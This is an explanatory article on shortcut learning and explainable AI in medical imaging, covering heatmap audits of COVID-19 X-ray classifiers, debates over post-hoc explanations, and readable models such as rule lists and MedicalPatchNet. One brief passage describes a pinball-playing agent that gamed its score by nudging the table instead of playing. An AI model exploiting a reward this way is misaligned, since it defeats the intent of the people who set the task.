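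The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's map was bright over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was bright over the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. When the researchers checked the collection, they found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The compilers had downloaded the photographs automatically from Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the competition that used the collection nor its participants noticed the tags for many years. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

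Lapuschkin and colleagues tested their suspicion by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's barely changed. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A watermark experiment in 2026 raised doubts about how much the bright corner in the heatmap shows by itself, but the Ferrari result doesn't depend on any heatmap.

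*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a similar test of a model that learns what ordinary pictures look like and flags exceptions. When horses were the exceptions, some of its heatmaps also highlighted the tag. The model gave high scores to bars, grids and fences as well.

A single heatmap can't show how often a classifier relies on a tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps from a whole category. SpRAy found four ways the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse: from the horse and rider, from hurdles and other signs of riding, from a tag in a portrait image, and from a tag in a landscape image.

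The neural network had passed the tag test, but SpRAy found that it used a different shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes from padding that the researchers had added at the edges of pictures because the network accepted only square images. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already checked the network's heatmaps by hand and missed the shortcut. When they changed the padding style, the network's output changed strongly.

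Dark areas of a heatmap can also show researchers what to investigate. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. The flippers were dark in its heatmaps. When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it never used the flippers. It nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch. Such nudging would soon have ended the turn on a real pinball machine.

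### The COVID-19 study

In 2020 several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these teams had taken the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all the others from another. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who examined these networks, described this to the Allen School as worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the typeface of a label, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Some standard remedies train a network to ignore where an image came from, but they fail here because a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also have to ignore the disease.

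DeGrave and colleagues assembled a similar collection for a 2021 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The positive cases were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, gathered by other researchers from scientific papers and websites. The negative cases came from a set of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Published papers usually gave instructions for building a network instead of the trained network, and training is partly random. The team therefore made hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

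The networks did very well on held-back X-rays from the same two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish X-rays, which seemed fairer because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-back images and poorly on the first collection. Although all the Spanish cases came from one region, the negative cases came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups covered different periods.

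A drop in performance can have other causes. Simpler models' performance dropped as much, so the networks' complexity was probably not the cause. The team also checked whether differences in the labels could explain the drop. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. The drop persisted when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, although the team did not yet know which ones.

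To find candidates, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines:

score of pixel i = average over baselines x′ of IGᵢ(x, x′)

The baselines were training X-rays of patients without COVID-19, so the maps showed what made the output for one X-ray differ from the output for typical negative ones. This choice also avoided the problems of a black baseline. The maps looked similar when the team took the baselines from the other collection instead.

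Some maps were bright over the lungs, as they should be. Many were also bright over the side markers, whose style differed between the sources, and over arrows and notes that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. The map for one positive X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners, and the map for another was bright only over the diaphragm. The shoulders and the outline of the heart also got high scores.

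Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm, the heart's outline or the edges of the image to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues thought these areas probably reflected how the patients were positioned and the direction of the X-ray beam. In the standard view, the beam enters through the patient's back. Patients too ill to get into position for this have a front-to-back X-ray instead, which makes the borders of the heart look different. If one source has more front-to-back images than the other, the heart's appearance can help a network identify the source.

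The team looked for the same features with a method that did not involve the classifiers. They trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. In this kind of network, one part alters images and another learns to distinguish the results from real ones. Converting an X-ray and then converting it back had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. It also often added or removed side markers and notes and changed the brightness of the borders.

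In the team's test, the classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays the opposite label, so the program had changed features they relied on. But it had changed the lungs as well as the markers, so the test could not show how much the markers contributed.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the side markers alone by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. In one pair, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, making the odds about a million times higher, and fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray, making them about 280 times lower. Because any pasted patch might disturb a network, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative X-ray's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive X-ray's score by more.

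The maps also suggested an experiment with the shoulders. The shoulders tended to be at the very top of positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones, and the maps were bright over them only in the positive X-rays. The team guessed that the networks were responding to shoulders in the upper corners, so they moved the collarbones and shoulders in a negative X-ray up into the corners. The predicted odds of COVID-19 became about 700 times higher, a bigger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. The map was now bright over the shoulders.

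These figures come from individual X-rays, so they don't show how often a marker or a shoulder decided the networks' answers, but they do show that changes with no medical meaning can have a very large effect. The saliency maps helped by suggesting what might be wrong, after the poor results in Spain had revealed a problem and before the edited X-rays confirmed the cause. Earlier research had already found that networks could exploit text on X-rays, so the side markers were not a complete surprise, and a shortcut that nobody suspects may be harder to find.

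Knowing which shortcut a model uses also makes it easier to repair the data. Janizek and DeGrave told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that doctors should help identify features a network might exploit. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still names patient positioning and text as shortcuts, and presents a free program that checks X-ray collections before training and selects images for people to review.

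### Shortcuts that work in new hospitals

External validation can miss shortcuts that also work in the new hospital, which is one reason developers need saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts do carry over. The same difference in patient positioning between positive and negative cases appeared in both of their collections, so a network could benefit from it in both. They also trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks worked well on images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in two places, a classifier that detects sex can gain accuracy in both without detecting the disease.

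DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half that performance in new hospitals and inferred that part of the rest came from shortcuts that still worked there, but they did not measure how much those shortcuts contributed.

Zech and colleagues had already described the problem with pneumonia detectors in 2018. They trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, where 34.2% and 1.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the images from the first two systems by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

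Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images and the metal side markers. But when the researchers divided X-rays from one hospital into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A heatmap that is bright over the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a network is ignoring the hospital, since that part of the image may also contain information that identifies it.

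Zech and colleagues also suggested that a pneumonia detector might learn to recognise X-rays from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Sicker patients get portable X-rays in many hospitals, so the detector could pass external validation, but it would be of limited use to doctors, who already know which patients are too ill to move.

Larger and more varied collections have not removed such cues. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 in another British hospital trust and from 0.59 to 0.71 in a Spanish hospital, although the Spanish collection also defined positive cases differently. Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs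 above 0.90.

The best network's maps highlighted the lower lungs, where signs of the disease often appear, but also the borders of the heart, notes on the image, wires and breathing tubes. The highlighted heart borders led Harkness and colleagues to check the records. Front-to-back X-rays made up 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negative ones, and the network gave more false alarms for front-to-back X-rays. This supports their suspicion that the network had learned to associate the front-to-back view with the disease.

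They also trained networks on X-rays cropped to the area around the lungs, which removed most of the notes. Performance in the British trust fell slightly, and the researchers thought the loss of shortcuts was the reason. The new maps still highlighted tubes and wires, which remained visible, but Harkness and colleagues describe these only as possible shortcuts. Erasing the tubes and wires and measuring the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers, would better test whether the networks rely on them.

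### Explanations for doctors

Researchers who audit a model can follow up a map with experiments, but a doctor deciding about one patient usually can't, so the argument for showing maps to doctors can't rely on such checks. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) reject the premise that an explanation must reproduce a model's actual reasoning to be useful. They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match the mental processes behind their judgements, yet we rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that they know to be false.

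One benefit they claim is functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the input changed. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. They argue that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output.

This argument does not cover every approximate explanation. Hatherley and colleagues themselves give the example of a manager who cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal, but is really concerned about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good reason, but the manager would still refuse if someone found the money. Similarly, a doctor who sees a heatmap over the lungs will make wrong predictions if the output really depends on a side marker. An explanation can leave out most of the computation and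 still give functional understanding, but it has to be right about which changes would affect the output.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that maps make doctors and AI more accurate together. Their main evidence is a trial by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than radiologists who saw only the model's score. Hatherley and colleagues quote the paper's claim that experts with heatmaps overruled the model more often when it was wrong. This was true of factory workers in the paper's other experiment, but radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the wrong outputs than those without them (50.8% against 57.7%). Their overall accuracy was higher because they accepted more of the correct outputs.

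Further trials could support or refute both of these claims, but a third claim is partly ethical. Hatherley and colleagues say a map can help a doctor justify a decision, even though it can't show that the model's output is correct. The doctor would combine the map with other information, such as how reliable the system is, who designed it and where it is known to fail. Trials can measure whether the resulting decisions are good, but people also have to decide what reasons a doctor owes a patient.

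Hatherley and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on spurious correlations, which is what DeGrave and colleagues used them for in the COVID-19 study. Hatherley and colleagues' defence therefore doesn't depend on maps being good at finding shortcuts, and the success of the COVID-19 study doesn't show that maps help doctors. They also accept that explanations can be biased or make people overconfident, but reply that human explanations have the same faults, and suggest precautions such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's. The comparison with people is fair, but it doesn't show whether adding a heatmap will lead to better decisions in a hospital.

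Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend a broader range of methods, including readable models. They answer seven criticisms:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| Explanations can be wrong, and people can manipulate them | Every technology has failures that users can learn to handle, and developers should use a simple readable model where possible |
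| People misread explanations | Researchers also misuse p-values, and the remedy is better training |
| Nobody has an objective measure of a good explanation | This is a real barrier, and researchers need more experiments and shared tests |
| Explanations may work for a model in general but not for one patient | This applies mostly to images |
| Trials are the proper way to evaluate a medical tool | Tools need proper trials, but explanations can complement them |
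| Medicine cannot give up performance for explainability | The right balance varies from case to case, and simple models sometimes perform as well |
| Explanations do not suit all users | Different users need different explanations |

The reply about individual patients depends on the kind of data. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a map highlights a kidney, a doctor can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Entries in a hospital record have clear meanings. If an attribution method singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose, Cinà and colleagues say, a doctor may be able to judge whether the output is sensible. A doctor might also distrust a prediction after seeing that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

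Cinà and colleagues argue that named variables are easier to judge than pixels, but they don't report an experiment that compares the two. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, physicians' accuracy on one prediction about lung cancer patients rose from 57% without a model to 65% with a model's predictions and SHAP scores for clinical variables. Because the physicians received the predictions and scores together, the scores may not have caused the improvement. Doctors can also misinterpret a named variable's score. In the earlier example of a disease related to blood pressure, a doctor could see that age had a high score and wrongly conclude that age was a risk factor.

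Cinà and colleagues say that critics offer a false choice between explanations and trials. They agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous evaluation and that a model's attributions are generally not evidence of what a treatment causes. But trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. If an explanation shows that a model is clinically implausible, developers can discard it before starting a trial. The COVID-19 networks that responded to side markers would be good candidates for such screening. Cinà and colleagues give no figures for how many trials this would save.

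Part of their case is about values. They think AI needs closer oversight than other medical interventions because it can spread quickly, may treat some groups of patients unfairly and can become less reliable when the data change. They also fear that care would become dehumanising if clinicians merely carried out the recommendations of systems they could not question. Giovanni Cinà, the lead author, disclosed that he worked part-time for the medical AI company Pacmed during the research.

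## The case for testing outcomes or using readable models instead

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these drugs to argue that medicine can accept opaque models too, as long as tests show they work. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) call the comparison with such drugs a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, although they defend readable ones.

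London would judge a model by its results, while Cynthia Rudin would replace an opaque model with one that people can read. Neither proposal relies on saliency maps or other post hoc explanations, and some people support both.

### Judging a model by its results

London accepts that some experts should be able to explain their decisions. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand, because they know the relevant causes well enough to calculate the loads. Doctors know far less about the causes they deal with, and medical theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because more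 of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though researchers use theories about the disease to choose them.

London concludes that a well-tested result in medicine often deserves more confidence than the theory meant to explain it. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler, some patients will get a wrong diagnosis. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when they don't benefit patients in some other way. Some of the public may agree. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard mention a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to value explanations above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

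An opaque model may have learned something dangerous that its accuracy figures don't show. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have sent these patients away. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate, readable model in which they could correct the score for asthma by hand.

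London replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care. It would be a mistake to use its output to answer a different question, such as how ill those patients would be without that care. Hospitals can prevent this by using each model only for decisions it has been tested on. The rule is sensible, but people can apply it only if they recognise that two decisions are different. In the pneumonia case, the odd score for asthma reveals the difference.

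London wants developers to test a model on data from varied settings and look for conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it after hospitals start to use it. The trials are important because a model that relies on a shortcut can sometimes pass external validation.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also want regulators to ask how a device performs in the hands of its intended users. They compare AI devices with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they have good reason to trust it if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other experts have examined it and the FDA has approved it. But Babic and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to products already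 on the market, usually without asking for a clinical trial. By their account, most of these devices therefore lacked the kind of evidence that makes it reasonable to trust a drug.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve anyone's health. Doctors have to act on its output, and people often reject an algorithm's advice after they see it make even a minor mistake, especially if they can't see how it works. A hospital might therefore help more patients with a less accurate model that its doctors understand and use. If so, always preferring the more accurate model could also cost lives.

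This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy figures from a laboratory. It is weaker against trials that measure patients' health, because doctors who ignored an opaque model would make it look less effective. London asks for such trials, so the two sides disagree mainly about what developers should build and hospitals should buy before anyone has run them.

### Why not test a model and explain it too?

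Cinà and colleagues think critics offer a false choice between trials and explanations, and they also doubt the comparison between AI and drugs. They point out that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because the operator has to understand it well enough to control the ways it can fail. An AI system may have more in common with the machine than with a drug. They add that doctors' ignorance of how some drugs work may itself be a problem, and so a poor model for AI. They think the need for explanations varies with the task. Software that speeds up scan reconstruction might not need any, while a tool that predicts complications might need them if doctors are to evaluate the reasons for its predictions.

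Critics argue that even when a model is well tested, adding a misleading explanation can leave a doctor worse off than giving no explanation.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unsuitable for supporting decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation instead. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation of one output is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a doctor who already suspects pneumonia in the lower part of one lung will be reassured by a heatmap that is bright there, even if the model responded to a wire.

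An auditor can make better use of the same maps. After examining thousands of them, an auditor may notice that many highlight the same corner, and can then edit the images and rerun the model, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse photographs. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes her as supporting this use of explanations. She said that doctors need a different kind of transparency, which tells them when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population.

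An explanation can give a doctor a false sense of understanding the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". In the usual arrangement they describe, a second algorithm finds a simple function whose outputs are close to those of the opaque model. The doctor sees the simple function, but the opaque model still makes the prediction, perhaps for quite different reasons. This description fits LIME better than it fits gradients or Integrated Gradients, which calculate their scores from the model itself. Those scores may be exact, but a doctor who doesn't know what they measure can still misread them.

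Babic and colleagues list several drawbacks. Doctors may fit an explanation into a familiar story about the patient and become too confident. Two nearly identical images may get very different explanations, and even experts may be unable to say why. After a mistake, an explanation that only approximates the model may lead investigators to the wrong cause. If the system has several opaque parts, investigators would have to piece together several partial explanations. If regulators required good explanations, developers might have to abandon the models that are hardest to approximate, even when those models are the most accurate.

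These costs show that adding an explanation isn't automatically an improvement, but not that explanations do more harm than good. That depends on how often they mislead doctors and how much they help at other times. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for researchers who use explanations to find hypotheses they can test. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps this way in their study of COVID-19 classifiers, so the two papers are compatible.

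*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds that explanations are unstable, inconsistent between methods and not tested enough in clinics. It warns that they may add more uncertainty to a model's output.

Babic and colleagues suggest letting users rerun a model with different inputs. For example, a doctor and the parents of a baby who may be born extremely early can use a computer aid to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. Each change is an intervention test, so it gives the user direct evidence about how the model behaves. Such tests are much harder with an X-ray than with a number the doctor can retype, because the doctor would need a way to alter one part of the image realistically.

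### Models that people can read

A doctor may have to use a model before anyone has tested it on similar patients, or combine its output with facts the model did not use. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares three ways of dealing with opaque medical models: explaining them after training, trusting them on the basis of tested reliability, and building readable models instead. Grote finds the last the most promising.

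Rudin argues for readable models partly because explanations of other models have limits. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one output in ten, and users don't know which ones.

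This is a good argument against explanations that imitate a whole model. But a saliency map for one X-ray could be right about which regions affected the model's output without being able to replace the model, because it doesn't predict what the model would do with the next patient's X-ray. Rudin's main complaint about saliency maps is instead that they don't show what the model does with the regions they highlight.

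An explanation may also predict a model's outputs correctly for the wrong reasons. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores. Their model gave weight to race as well as to age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS doesn't appear to be linear. The journalists' model might have used race to compensate for errors in how it represented the effects of age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it's entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race at all, but outsiders can't check because the company keeps the formula secret.

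Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if at least one of these statements is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Longer questionnaires also create more chances for typing mistakes. Rudin calculates that if clerks got 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the questionnaires would contain an error.

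A scoring system gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The one below, which Rudin also uses as an example, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. A learning algorithm chose both the features and the points.

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two previous arrests | 1 |
| More previous arrests, above a second threshold | 1 |
| Previous arrests under local ordinances | 1 |
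| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The user adds up the points and looks up the risk:

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

so each point multiplies the odds of an arrest by e, or about 2.7. Someone aged 22 with two previous arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. With the same record, a person of 30 has a risk of 50.0% and a person of 45 has a risk of 26.9%. Nobody needs an attribution method to find out how much age matters. A judge can also see what the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it.

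An additive model works in a similar way, but can replace each fixed number of points with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here b is a constant, x₁ might be the patient's blood pressure and x₂ the patient's age. The user reads the first curve's value at the patient's blood pressure and the second curve's value at the patient's age, then adds both to the constant. The infection model from earlier, 3a + 2ab, isn't purely additive, but some additive models allow an extra term for a pair of features. In such a model, the 2 points for having both symptoms would be a separate term, so nobody would have to divide them between the fever and the cough.

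People can still draw the wrong conclusion from a model they can read. In the earlier example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age, a good additive model would subtract points for older patients to correct their blood pressure readings. A doctor who saw this might conclude that age protects people from the disease. London argues more generally that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes and try to act on them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Ghassemi described an experiment in her talk in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula.

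Hatherley and colleagues, in their 2025 defence of post hoc explanations, add that even a perfect account of how a model reached its output would not be enough to justify accepting that output. Readable models therefore need testing on patients as well. But with a readable model, developers and doctors can examine the rule itself before and after the test, instead of guessing at it from a heatmap.

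### What readable models cost in accuracy

London's charge of lethal prejudice applies only if readable models are less accurate. Rudin says they often aren't, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as entries in a hospital record. One of her examples is a 2018 competition to predict who would fail to repay credit. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but one team submitted an additive model instead. It was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.

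Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. When her team applied different algorithms to a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a readable model. Cinà and colleagues cite another medical example, Letham and colleagues' readable model for predicting strokes, which matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithm.

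All of these comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, and Rudin helped to build several of the readable models. The pneumonia network, however, was more accurate than the readable model that Caruana and colleagues preferred. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that accuracy has often fallen when researchers restricted a model to make it easier to understand. The evidence supports trying a readable model first on this kind of data, but not assuming that it will always be as good.

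Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. With limited data, many different models may predict almost equally well. Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. Very different algorithms often achieve similar accuracy on the same data, so she suspects that large Rashomon sets are common. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

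Finding the model can take a lot of work. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Larger problems can be much harder, and experts still have to decide what would count as readable in their field. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to construct a medical scoring system by hand.

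Companies may have little reason to build readable models, because it is hard to charge for a list of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should at least have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. These reports would also provide better evidence than a collection of successful examples about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

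Readable models are harder to build for images than for hospital records, because a short list of pixels wouldn't mean anything to a reader. Babic and colleagues expect restrictions on complexity to reduce accuracy most for images and genetic data, and say that a general requirement for readable models would mean giving up deep learning. Rudin proposes making part of a deep network readable. One such network compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The output is a weighted sum of these similarities, and Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues adapted to make them.

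### An X-ray model that adds up patches

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, describe a simpler design for chest X-rays. Their program cuts each image, which is 512 pixels wide and high, into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. A neural network examines each patch separately, with no information about the other 63, and gives it a score for each label. The program then averages the 64 scores for a label and turns the average, Z, into a probability:

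Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−Z))

A positive score raises the probability of the label and a negative score lowers it. Suppose four patches each score 32 for fluid around the lungs and the other sixty score 0. The average is then 2 and the probability is 88%. If one of the four had scored 0 instead, the average would be 1.5 and the probability 82%. The heatmap can display the same 64 scores that the model averaged, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the output.

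MedicalPatchNet also avoids the problem of dividing shared points, because it has no rule that adds points only when two patches show something together. This is a disadvantage for some diseases. For example, congestion in the lungs often occurs with an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs. The model can add up the evidence from the heart and the lungs, but it can't add extra points for the combination.

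Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on 223,414 X-rays from CheXpert, which has 14 labels. They also trained EfficientNet-B0, the type of network that scores the patches, on whole X-rays. On the ten labels for which radiologists had outlined the relevant areas, the average AUROC was 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for the standard network. On all 14 labels it was 0.902 and 0.911, which works out to a gap of about 0.03 in the standard network's favor on the other four labels, including pneumonia. Wienholt and colleagues report that the two models perform equally well except on pneumonia. Across all the labels, MedicalPatchNet detected 76.3% of positive cases, compared with 79.8% for the standard network, but gave slightly fewer false alarms.

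The loss was small overall, but it may matter to a hospital that wants to detect pneumonia. The researchers tested both models on X-rays from the same collection as their training data, so the results don't show which would do better in a new hospital. EfficientNet-B0 is also a modest baseline. The researchers chose it because it performs well without much computation, and a network that can use the whole image might benefit more from being larger.

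Wienholt and colleagues also tested whether the maps pointed to the right place. A map scored a hit if its brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. MedicalPatchNet's raw patch scores had an average hit rate of 48.5%, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the standard network. They report that their model had the highest hit rate on nine of the ten labels. However, for each label they counted the better of two versions of its map, one with the raw scores and one with the scores multiplied by the model's final probability. The raw scores, which the model averages, did worse than Grad-CAM on six labels. Their higher average came from large leads on a few others, especially medical devices and collapsed lungs. The adjusted scores beat Grad-CAM on nine labels and averaged 47.1%.

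The researchers also divided the area shared by the map and the radiologists' outline by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. When they included the models' false alarms and missed cases, the adjusted version of MedicalPatchNet scored highest, but only 0.069. When they counted only correct detections, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored highest with 0.238, compared with 0.168 for MedicalPatchNet.

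Wienholt and colleagues warn that none of these figures measures whether a map is faithful. They imagine a network that detects fractures only from the letters R and L at the edge of the X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the letters and never score a hit, while a map that highlighted random bones would sometimes score one by luck. The better argument for MedicalPatchNet is its design, which guarantees that nothing outside a patch affects that patch's raw score. This guarantee doesn't fully extend to the program's optional smoother maps, because each one averages the results from up to 4,096 shifted versions of the X-ray.

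The score still doesn't show which features of the patch the model used. The network that produces it is as opaque as any other image classifier, although its input is smaller. In one X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly labelled as showing a collapsed lung, its map followed the course of a chest tube. A person could identify the shortcut because the tube was long and easy to see. If a bright patch had contained both the tube and the edge of a lung, its score wouldn't have shown which of them the network used. The hospital-detection experiment by Zech and colleagues suggests that even a patch over the lungs may contain information about where the image came from.

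MedicalPatchNet therefore shows how much each patch contributed to a prediction but not how the network scored that patch, whereas a judge can read the whole of a scoring system. Babic and colleagues argue that how much accuracy to give up for readability depends on the decision. To detect irregular heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate model even if it was opaque. But if a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used predictions of kidney damage to decide who could have one, they would accept a less accurate, readable model so that the hospital could set out its rules, and the reasons for them, before it had to turn anyone away.

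## Whether a map reflects what the model learned

MedicalPatchNet's raw patch scores must depend on the model, but a post hoc map might not. Because the outline of a bird is already in the photograph, a method could draw a convincing map of the bird while making little use of the network that recognised it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from several attribution methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output.

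### Randomising the network

To find out which methods depend on what a network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained to label photographs, and replaced its parameters with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the image in 17 steps, redrawing the map of the same photograph after each one, until nothing the network had learned was left. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

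In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the smaller networks' training pictures, so that a 3 might be labelled as a 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new pictures this network could only guess. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method draws the same map for both networks, the map can't explain how the picture relates to its label.

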